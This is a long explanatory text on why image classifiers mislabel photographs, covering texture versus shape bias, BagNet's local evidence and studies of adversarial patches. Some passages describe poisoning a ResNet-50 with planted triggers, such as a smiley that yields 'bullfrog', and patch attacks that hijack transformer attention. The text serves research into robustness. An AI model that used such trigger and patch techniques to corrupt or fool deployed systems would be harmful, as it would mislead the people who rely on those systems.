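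A larger test on mislabelled photographs suggests that such influences are common. When the researchers covered the most suspicious areas outside the main object, the correct label became more probable on average and the wrong one less probable. Covering the same number of randomly chosen pixels outside the object had no detectable effect.

### Deliberately teaching a false association

With an ordinary network, we can only infer why an object changes the label. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by creating their own associations between objects and labels. They further trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, some of which they had deliberately mislabelled. In one case, they gave the label "cicada" to pictures that happened to contain a fork.

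The team changed roughly 850 of the 1.28 million training pictures. Afterwards, the fork caused the network to label pictures "cicada" in 30.8% of tests, and a doughnut caused it to label them "spoonbill", a wading bird, in 42.8%. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, even though the team had planted twelve associations at once.

These results show directly that planting an everyday object in a small share of the training pictures can be enough for that object to change a network's label. ImageNet's photographers didn't plant anything, but their pictures contain many objects that regularly appear together, such as forks and food. Training a network to predict the labels doesn't by itself teach it to ignore these combinations.

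Associations were much stronger with a fixed picture than with forks. The team pasted a smiley face, covering about 8% of the image, into one training picture in 3,000 and labelled those pictures "bullfrog". The smiley then produced the label "bullfrog" in 95.8% of tests. The smiley looked nearly the same each time, whereas forks vary in shape, size and position.

The planted associations also let the team test whether methods like SNAFUE help people understand a network. The team showed generated or selected pictures to 1,000 people and asked them to choose the object responsible from eight options. Identifying what matters about a picture proved harder than finding one that changes the label. SNAFUE was among the best methods, but no single method led people to the right answer more than half of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

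In a related test, the team gave 16 methods pictures containing the planted patch and checked whether each method highlighted it. Only occlusion, which moves a grey square over the picture, consistently did better than a simple edge detector.

### When the object seems out of place

Pasting an object into a picture also puts it in a new context. In an often reproduced example from Wang and colleagues (2017), a guitar pasted in front of a monkey in a jungle made a network label the monkey as a person and the guitar as a bird. A likely explanation is that the network had learned to associate guitars with people and jungles with birds. But the guitar also covers part of the monkey, and one picture isn't enough to separate the two effects.

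In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room. They tested object detectors, which locate and label several objects in a scene, so the results don't directly show how an ImageNet classifier would behave. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, a detector correctly found a chair and a cup before the elephant was added, but afterward it called the chair a couch and missed the cup. In different trials, it identified the elephant correctly, called it a sheep or overlooked it.

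Some of these errors affected objects far from the elephant, so the elephant can't have caused them by covering the objects. Tsotsos told the magazine that near the end of such a network, features from every location can interfere with every output. Classifiers also combine information from the whole picture, so the same kind of interference could change their labels if it were strong enough.

The researchers' broader explanation is that people look again when a scene is confusing, whereas these detectors process it only once. This is a reasonable guess, but pasting an elephant into a picture doesn't test it. A test would need to compare otherwise similar systems with and without the ability to look again.

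### The apple labelled "iPod"

A pasted object can also carry writing. In the best-known example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021), CLIP labels a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten "iPod" note attached to it as "iPod". The Decoder describes other examples from the same research, including a dog labeled "pizza" because of the word "pizza" and a poodle labeled "piggy bank" after someone added several dollar signs to the picture.

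"Granny Smith" and "iPod" are ImageNet labels, but CLIP learned from captions rather than from ImageNet's labels. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each possible label. CLIP turns the picture and the texts into vectors, then picks the label whose text vector is most similar to the picture's. Many of its training pictures contained words that also appeared in their captions, so learning to read would have helped CLIP match pictures to captions.

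This connects the written word directly to the label, unlike in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. An ImageNet network learns "iPod" as one of 1,000 numbered categories and is not given the spelling of the name. It could still learn to recognise the word from photographs of the product or its packaging, but it would have to do so separately for each label. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* links the weakness to CLIP's high level of abstraction, because the same internal unit can respond both to a thing and to symbols for it.

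The mistake also depends on which labels CLIP is given. The picture does contain the word "iPod", and a list with only "Granny Smith" and "iPod" has no option for an apple with a note on it. People who experimented with CLIP soon after the paper appeared found that these errors were much less common when the labels mentioned the piece of paper. CLIP had therefore detected more of the scene than its one-word answer showed.

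## A cat with elephant skin: texture against shape

A pasted traffic light or a handwritten note adds an object to the picture, whereas a leopard-print sofa is a single ordinary object with an unusual surface. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a photograph of one to CaffeNet, a CNN similar to AlexNet. The network returned label 290, which is "jaguar" in the usual numbering of ImageNet's labels, although the list also includes "studio couch". Khurshudov then tried image-recognition services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, and reports that none of them recognized the sofa after he rotated the picture by 90 degrees.

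He suspected that the network had learned to recognise big cats by their spots alone. Jaguars have large rosettes with a dot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots, so the pattern is a convenient way to tell them apart. Body shape is harder to use because a cat may be curled up or facing away, while a CNN can add up matches with the spot pattern wherever they occur. Training does little to correct this reliance on spots, because spotted sofas are rare. In a collection of 99 leopards and one such sofa, a classifier that always answers "leopard" is right 99% of the time.

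ImageNet has plenty of sofas, so the relevant imbalance is between spotted cats and other spotted things. The explanation is plausible, but Khurshudov called it a guess, and one sofa isn't enough evidence to tell whether networks generally prefer texture to shape.

### Pictures with two defensible labels

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. In their best-known example, a cat has the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled the ordinary photograph of the cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. For the version with elephant skin, its top three labels were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%.

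These percentages imply that the difference between the tabby and elephant logits shifted by at least 8.6, compared with at least 8 for the toaster sticker. For the ordinary cat, "Indian elephant" ranked below the third label, which had 3.3%, so the tabby logit was higher than the elephant logit by at least ln(71.1/3.3) ≈ 3.1. With the elephant skin, all labels below the top three, including tabby, shared at most about 0.25%, allowing for rounding, so the elephant logit was higher by at least ln(63.9/0.25) ≈ 5.5.

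The team made the pictures by style transfer, which uses a trained CNN to separate a picture's layout from its surface. Write $F_i(c)$ for the strength of feature $i$ at position $c$ in one of the network's layers. For the cat, the method keeps the values $F_i(c)$ themselves, which record where each feature occurs. For the elephant skin, it keeps only the sums

$$G_{ij} = \sum_c F_i(c)\,F_j(c) .$$

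Each sum measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ occur together. It runs over all positions, so it contains no information about where they occur. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout matches the cat's and its sums match the elephant skin's.

The experiment used 16 categories: five animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), five vehicles (cars, trucks, boats, bicycles and airplanes) and six everyday objects (chairs, clocks, knives, bottles, ovens and keyboards). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. An animal's texture was its skin or fur, while a "bottle" texture was a photograph of many bottles side by side. They kept only photographs that all four of their test networks labelled correctly, so a network that later failed to choose "cat" had at least recognised that cat in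 the original photograph. They then made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape with a texture, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people classified the same pictures. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the main text, or 200 according to the appendix. A noise pattern followed, to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with the networks fairer. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. The networks' outputs used their usual 1,000 labels, which the team grouped into the 16 categories.

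### How to compute shape bias

Let $n_s$ be the number of pictures that receive the label of their shape and $n_t$ the number that receive the label of their texture. Then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t} .$$

| Who classified the pictures | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% |

The formula ignores pictures that receive a third label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. It gave the shape label to 11.7% and the texture label to 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%. The remaining 40% received neither label, so a shape bias of about 20% doesn't mean that the network gave the texture label to 80% of the pictures.

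When Geirhos and colleagues asked another group of people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture's category, the group still had a substantial shape bias. The networks' texture bias was less stable, and it weakened in a control experiment where the researchers filled the silhouettes of objects with texture and left the background white.

### Training on painted photographs

To test whether the bias toward texture is built into CNNs, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A gazelle might have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer indicates the label, though its outline mostly still does.

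A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary pictures. The architecture was the same, so the texture bias must come largely from the training pictures. The training and test pictures also used different style-transfer methods, which makes it less likely that the network had just learned one method's quirks.

The network trained only on stylised pictures had a stronger shape bias, but it labelled only 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture gave 74.6% accuracy, and a further round of training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%.

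Training on stylised pictures carried over to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The network trained on stylised pictures had the right label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4% of stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training encourages a shortcut, since textures are enough to label most photographs and training therefore does little to make the network learn anything else.

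### How cropping favours texture

Hermann and colleagues traced much of the bias to random cropping, a routine step in training. Networks usually train on crops that can cover as little as 8% of the original photograph and are enlarged to full size. A small crop of a gazelle may contain only part of its flank, but the label is still "gazelle". Many training pictures therefore lack the animal's outline, but most still show its fur.

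When the team used only central crops, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and AlexNet's rose from 28.2% to 37.5%. They then returned to random crops and added several changes that make textures less reliable, one after another:

| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
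| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

None of these pictures looks like a painting, yet the last network chose shape over texture most of the time. It still chose shape much less often than people, who did so 95.9% of the time, and its accuracy had fallen by 5.5 percentage points.

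Architecture mattered much less. A version of ResNet-50 that used local attention instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a convolutional network trained in the same way.

The networks also contained more information about shape than their labels suggested. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recover either the shape or the texture category from ResNet-50's final feature maps, before the network averages them. It got the shape right 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy on shape was lower when the classifier used the averaged maps. This makes sense, because averaging over the 49 positions keeps how strongly each feature occurs but discards where it occurs.

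### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the usual reading of these experiments. They point out that the "texture" in the pictures often includes colours and recognisable pieces of contour. It also fills both the object and the background, so a network that adds up local evidence gets far more for the texture than for the shape. The human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

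Another result supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raises the networks' shape scores, even though the objects don't change.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 tiles and shuffled the tiles, which they treat as removing global and local shape respectively. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, and this time people chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives the accuracy on altered pictures as a share of the accuracy on the originals:

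| Who classified the pictures | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
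| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle causes by far the largest loss for the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance.

The smoothing removes only part of the texture, though. By the team's measure, pictures treated with nearly the same filter kept about 52% of their texture and 80% of their shape. ResNet-50 therefore kept 80% of its accuracy with roughly half of the texture still there, which doesn't show how accurate it would be with none. Its accuracy also fell about ten times as much as people's did (20.5% compared with 2.1%), so it still depended on texture more than they did.

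Shuffling also creates straight seams where the tiles no longer fit together. In a 224 by 224 picture, the coarse grid makes about 900 pixels of seam and the fine grid about 2,240. Scattered black tiles, which also create many artificial edges, were very disruptive to ResNet-50 in other experiments, so part of its loss here may come from the seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of artefact and note that modern training sometimes includes pictures with erased parts, which may prepare a network for broken-up ones.

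The dispute is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a photograph of many bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. An eye or the outline of a rosette could count as texture in one study and as local shape in the other. The two results are compatible if ResNet-50 relies on small patterns of both kinds and makes little use of how they are arranged across the whole object.

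### Why the two tests can disagree

A network can favor texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still classify well from shape alone. As an invented example, suppose a cat's outline adds 4 to the "cat" logit and its fur adds 6, while the highest logit among the other classes is 3. Without the fur, the label is still "cat", by 4 to 3. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 6 to the "elephant" logit, the label becomes "elephant", by 6 to 4.

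| Picture | Cat | Strongest other label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10 | 3 | cat |
| Cat without fur texture | 4 | 3 | cat |
| Cat fur without an outline | 6 | 3 | cat |
| Cat with elephant skin | 4 | 6 | elephant |

The conflict test would give this network a shape bias of zero, and the suppression test would show that it doesn't need texture at all. Both results are correct, because the conflict test measures which cue is stronger when the two disagree, while the suppression test measures whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image.

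Each test also corresponds to a different local edit. Covering part of a gazelle with a grey square removes evidence, so the suppression test better predicts the effect. Pasting lion fur onto the gazelle's flank adds evidence for another label, which is closer to a conflict.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that people often can't tell what the textures in the conflict test are meant to be. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for the shapes but 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

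The usual score also doesn't measure how well a network recognises shape or texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can even rise as accuracy falls, as it did when Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits.

Restricting the answers to 16 categories also affects the measured shape bias. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the restricted test records "cat". On average, the CNNs in the study got 4% of shapes and 21% of textures right when all labels counted, but 20% and 30% with the restricted list. From these averages, the shape bias would be roughly 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

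Kim and colleagues built a replacement that presents shape and texture in separate pictures. For each of $N$ pictures, they find the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the network's labels and compute

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i} .$$

A correct label ranked first contributes 1, one ranked second contributes 1/2, and one ranked hundredth contributes 1/100. A network's texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures.

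The new score is weaker evidence against texture bias than it looks. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They also aimed to make the two sets about equally recognisable. A preference close to one half partly results from this design, and it doesn't tell us which cue a classifier would rely on more in a photograph of a gazelle, where both are present.

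### From a whole skin to a small patch

None of these experiments shows that a small piece of texture can change a label. The elephant skin covers the entire cat and the background. The pictures show which cues count towards a label, but to change the label, a local edit also has to outweigh the cues it leaves unchanged.

A rough calculation suggests how hard that would be with natural texture. ResNet-50 averages its final scores over 49 positions, each corresponding to about 2% of the picture. Replacing the cat's whole surface with elephant skin moved the difference between the two logits by at least 8.6. If the shift were 8.6 and each position contributed equally, elephant skin at one position would move the difference by less than 0.2. In the invented example of a clear gazelle photograph, the lion logit started 6 below the gazelle logit, so a texture of this strength would need to cover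 about 70% of the picture to close the gap. If the full shift were 20, it would need to cover 30%.

Real networks don't divide the evidence so evenly. One position's score depends on a wide area of the picture, and a distinctive piece such as an eye could count for much more than plain skin. Still, the estimate fits the finding that small photographs of a target, pasted into random pictures, hardly ever produced the target's label. By this estimate, a computed patch would need an effect about 34 times as strong as the elephant skin's to close a gap of 6 from a single position.

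Texture bias is at most part of the explanation for label flips caused by small edits. It helps explain why a patch of fur can add evidence for "lion" without a lion's outline. But the label changes to "lion" only if the original label's score was just slightly higher than the score for "lion", or if the patch has an unusually strong effect.

### Does a preference for shape protect a network?

In the most direct test, training networks to use shape instead of texture made them significantly more vulnerable to patches. Naseer and colleagues computed a single patch to use on many pictures, then compared networks trained on stylised pictures with networks trained on ordinary ones. The result held for both CNNs and vision transformers, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on texture made networks vulnerable to patches.

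They attribute this to a trade-off between shape bias and robustness, but the comparison doesn't isolate shape bias. They trained the stylised transformers without the usual data augmentation, which made training unstable. One of them, a DeiT-S, reached a shape bias of 93% but labelled only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A network with such low accuracy may be easier to fool for reasons unrelated to shape.

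Comparisons between architectures don't show that shape bias consistently protects classifiers either. DeiT-S has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 when both are trained on ordinary photographs. It also handled missing tiles far better, and Naseer and colleagues found vision transformers more robust to their general-purpose patch. But when Gu and colleagues computed a separate one-tile patch for each picture, the patches fooled DeiT-S about twice as often as ResNet-50.

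Adversarial training gives only uncertain evidence that shape helps, because its measured effect on shape bias depends on the test pictures. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that CNNs trained on adversarial noise have a strong shape bias, and one such network almost never gave the target label in the ImageNet-Patch tests, which used patches made with other networks. But Kim and colleagues found that this training raised shape preference only on the older conflict pictures. On their own pictures, it had no significant effect on preference and didn't make the networks more sensitive to shape or texture.

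The evidence for plain covers is indirect. Cutout, which hides part of each training picture, raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 only from 19.5% to 21.4% in tests by Hermann and colleagues. Learning to classify partly hidden objects apparently doesn't require much shift from texture to shape. This is reasonable, since an animal's fur is usually still visible when a cover hides part of its outline.

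Shape bias is also a poor explanation for robustness to noise, blur and bad weather. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on 15 such corruptions and found that training on both stylised and ordinary pictures, rather than ordinary pictures alone, reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. But the network trained only on stylised pictures, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the network trained only on ordinary pictures. The greater variety of training pictures may have helped more than the preference for shape.

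*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) trained networks on ordinary pictures, stylised pictures and pictures of edges, which gave them increasingly strong shape biases. Burgert and colleagues cite it as evidence that stylised pictures can improve robustness independently of shape bias. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) describes a causal link between shape bias and robustness as only a hypothesis, even though the two often rise together. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) applied proper statistical tests to published methods for reducing texture bias and found that several had no significant effect.

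Researchers could test this better by training several copies of one architecture to have different shape biases but similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. They could then compare the copies on grey squares, pasted fur and patches computed separately for each network.

### Shape bias in newer models

Networks that learn from captions rely on cues more like people do than the classic ResNet-50 does. In the suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was the closest network to people. After the fine shuffle, it kept 75.8% of its accuracy, compared with 76.3% for people. But CLIP also differs from ResNet-50 in its architecture and number of training images, so the captions may not fully explain the difference.

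*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares standard image networks with networks trained with added guidance from language, using small pictures whose shape and texture come from different categories. The standard networks relied mostly on texture, while the language-guided ones relied much more on shape.

Networks trained without captions can also prefer shape. Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without labels or captions. They gave each network a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. All three OpenCLIP networks and all three DINOv2 networks had a statistically significant preference for shape on the new pictures, but only one of the three OpenCLIP networks did on the older conflict pictures. In both families, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both shape and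 texture.

Other work tries to produce a preference for shape by changing the order and quality of a network's training pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) models these pictures on human visual development. It reports shape bias as the median of the scores for each category, so its results may differ from an average over all pictures, even for the same network.

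Scores for the chat models of 2026 are hard to find. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gavrikov and colleagues as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human way, but this doesn't settle how the newest ones behave. A conflict test would also have to allow for free-form answers such as "a cat with the skin of an elephant", which names both cues correctly but isn't covered by the standard formula.

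## A network that sees only small pieces of the image

Geirhos and colleagues tested shape and texture by changing the pictures, while Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed the network in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their CNN, BagNet, can't detect the outline of a large object because it processes a photograph in small squares and ignores where each square came from. It averages the evidence from all the squares, so we can calculate exactly how much a local edit must change that evidence to flip the label.

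### How BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which use no information from neighbouring positions. This shrinks the receptive field from 483 pixels to 9, 17 or 33, depending on the version. The rest of the network works as in ResNet-50, so each label's logit is still an average of local scores, but each score now depends on one small square of the image.

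The approach resembles classifying a document by counting its words and ignoring their order. Brendel and Bethge point out that a photograph of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle would.

With 17-pixel squares, each about 0.6% of the picture, BagNet had the right label among its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as good as AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, it did so for 87.6%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports top-1 accuracy of 41.4% for 9-pixel squares, 55.1% for 17 and 61.3% for 33, compared with roughly 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So a network can label most ImageNet photographs correctly without information about how the larger parts of an object fit together.

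### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Every square has its own scores, so Brendel and Bethge could look up which squares gave the most evidence for each label. For the tench, a large fish, these squares often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. Text was strong evidence for "book jacket", even when it appeared on T-shirts and websites.

Squares like these can affect the label more than the object itself does. BagNet labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like the edges of an apple. It labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of prominent lettering. VGG-16 also mislabelled both photographs, although it can combine information from the whole picture. Nobody had edited either photograph, so small regions can apparently decide a label without any attack.

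### Do ordinary CNNs behave like BagNet?

If an ordinary CNN worked like BagNet, moving a picture's small features around wouldn't change its label. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on scrambled pictures that kept the local features but not their arrangement. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% (probably top-5), although many of the objects were hard for people to recognise. But the scrambling method keeps the same kind of sums as style transfer, and is known to work for VGG networks but not for ResNets. The pictures therefore preserve much of what VGG-16 responds to, which gives it an advantage over people. We also can't infer from this result how a ResNet would do.

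BagNet also makes a prediction about covers. If several covers are far enough apart, no square contains parts of two of them, so their effects on a logit simply add up. Write $\delta_i$ for the change that cover $i$ makes to photograph $x$. Then

$$z(x) - z\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[z(x) - z(x+\delta_i)\big] .$$

The left side is the drop in the logit when all the covers are present, and the right side adds up the drops each cover causes alone. Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into grids and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hides about a quarter of the picture. They measured how closely the two sides correlated in ordinary CNNs. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger ones.

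A high correlation is weaker evidence than equality, though. If the joint effect were always half the sum, the correlation would still be perfect.

Ordinary CNNs depend on many of the same parts of an image as BagNet. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 eight-pixel squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet, about 13% of each picture. The average probability of the leading label fell to 15% for VGG-16, 26% for ResNet-50 and 37% for ResNet-152. Four standard methods that choose the squares using each network's own internals lowered the probability less, and the most effective of them left ResNet-50 at 38%. All of these masks create artificial edges, so the edges don't explain why masking BagNet's choices had the largest effect.

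### How a small region can win the average

Suppose BagNet labels a photograph "gazelle" and the strongest rival is "lion". Let $d_c$ be the gazelle score minus the lion score at position $c$. Apart from a constant, the margin $m$ is the average of $d_c$ over all positions. A local edit changes $d_c$ only where it overlaps a square. If it touches a fraction $f$ of the positions, and changes $d_c$ there by $\overline{\Delta d}$ on average, then

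$$\Delta m = f \times \overline{\Delta d} .$$

"Lion" wins when $m$ falls below zero, so gazelle's lead at the touched positions must fall by more than $m/f$ on average. With a margin of 2 and $f = 0.1$, it must fall by more than 20.

The fraction $f$ is usually larger than the share of the picture that the edit covers, because the edit also affects squares that it only partly overlaps. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a formula for this. An edit $p$ pixels wide touches at most

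$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions in each direction, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ is the distance between neighbouring squares. The table applies the formula to a 32-pixel edit, which covers 2% of the picture, assuming that the squares start 8 pixels apart:

| Width of BagNet's squares | Positions touched | Share of positions | Fall needed for a margin of 2 |
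|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 25 of 729 | 3.4% | 58 |
| 17 pixels | 36 of 676 | 5.3% | 38 |
| 33 pixels | 64 of 576 | 11.1% | 18 |

Smaller squares make it harder for a local edit to win, but they also make the network less accurate.

An ordinary object may rarely cause such large changes, but the network's local scores have no upper limit, so an attacker can search for pixels that produce extreme ones. Xiang and colleagues added adversarial patches covering 3% of the picture to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9% of them. Their plot of the local logits above 20 showed that the patches tended to create extremely large values for the wrong label.

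Classifying ordinary images hardly requires such large scores. Brendel and Bethge replaced every local score in the 33-pixel BagNet with 0 or 1, depending on whether it passed a threshold. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. Unlimited scores therefore add little accuracy but give a patch much of its power to change the label, which is why some defences cap or mask large scores.

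### When one region changes another

ResNet-50 also averages 49 local scores, so the same formula applies. But its receptive fields are wider than the image, so a patch can affect every position. With $f = 1$, an average fall of just over 2 is enough to overcome a margin of 2.

In practice, a patch has much less influence on distant positions, because each local score depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field. In the attack by Xiang and colleagues, the share of positions whose own top label was wrong rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, or about 12 more positions out of 49. The patch's area was equal to only about one and a half positions, so it must have changed the scores of many regions that it didn't cover.

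In BagNet, a patch changes only the scores of the squares it overlaps, so those changes are enough to predict its effect. The formula can't predict the effect in a deep CNN, where a patch can alter how the network processes an uncovered part of the gazelle, and two edits together can have an effect that neither has alone. It also fails for a vision transformer that computes its logits from a class token, because that model doesn't average local scores.

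### Attention drawn to a patch

Self-attention uses a weighted average, and a patch can change the weights. Suppose a network computes the margin between its current label and a rival in a single attention step, from 197 vectors that each favour the current label by 2. If the weights are equal, one edited vector must favour the rival by more than 392 to flip the label. If the edited vector also receives 94% of the weight, it only needs to favour the rival by about 0.13.

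Gu and colleagues, who attributed DeiT's weakness against computed tiles to attention, combined the attention weights of successive layers into maps. In these maps, attention moved towards computed tiles and away from tiles with ordinary damage.

Gradient maps, which the team could also draw for ResNet-50, supported the same conclusion. A single tile covers 0.5% of the picture. A computed tile contained 2.2% of the total gradient towards the wrong label in DeiT-S and 0.55% in ResNet-50. The transformer's gradient was somewhat concentrated on the tile, but nearly 98% of it was elsewhere. Gradient maps can also fail to highlight a patch that determines the label, so the attention maps are more direct evidence.

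Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one tile can attract attention from nearly all the others at once. An attention score compares a "query" computed from one vector with a "key" computed from another. In the trained transformers they examined, the queries could lie close together, with the keys in a separate cluster some distance away. If a patch moves its own key towards the queries, that key can become the best match for most of them.

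Standard attacks mostly overlook this weakness. The softmax often makes the attention weights insensitive to small changes, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance on how to shift them. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a goal that directly raises the attention scores before the softmax. They put a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how many the networks still labelled correctly:

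| Network | No patch | Standard attack | Attack that also targets attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The standard attack was already very effective against ViT-B, so the extra goal mainly removed the last few correct answers. The corner position also favours ResNet-50 in this comparison, because ResNets are most vulnerable near the centre.

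Tests on DETR, an object detector that combines a CNN with a transformer, give better evidence that diverted attention can itself cause errors. Researchers computed a patch solely to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, without using the detector's output. In one version of DETR, this patch covered less than 0.64% of the image and reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1. A patch designed to change the output directly reduced the score only to 31.8. In versions with a shallower CNN, the attention patch had a much smaller advantage or none.

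*STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision transformers, still uses this explanation. It describes a patch as increasing the attention to its own tile and so steering the class token.

### Confident labels from a tenth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of a photograph an ordinary CNN needs to label it confidently. (This is a different Carter from the one who worked on activation atlases.) Their method removes pixels in small batches, starting with those that seem to matter least, to find a small set that still gives the network at least 90% confidence in its label. For Inception v3, this set averaged 9.14% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels.

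The remaining pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. The team calls this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a label in pixels that are meaningless to a person.

In BagNet's maps, by contrast, backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer contributed very little. The two results are compatible because a set of pixels can be enough to produce a label without being the main evidence for it in the full photograph. There may also be many such sets, and the search only has to find one.

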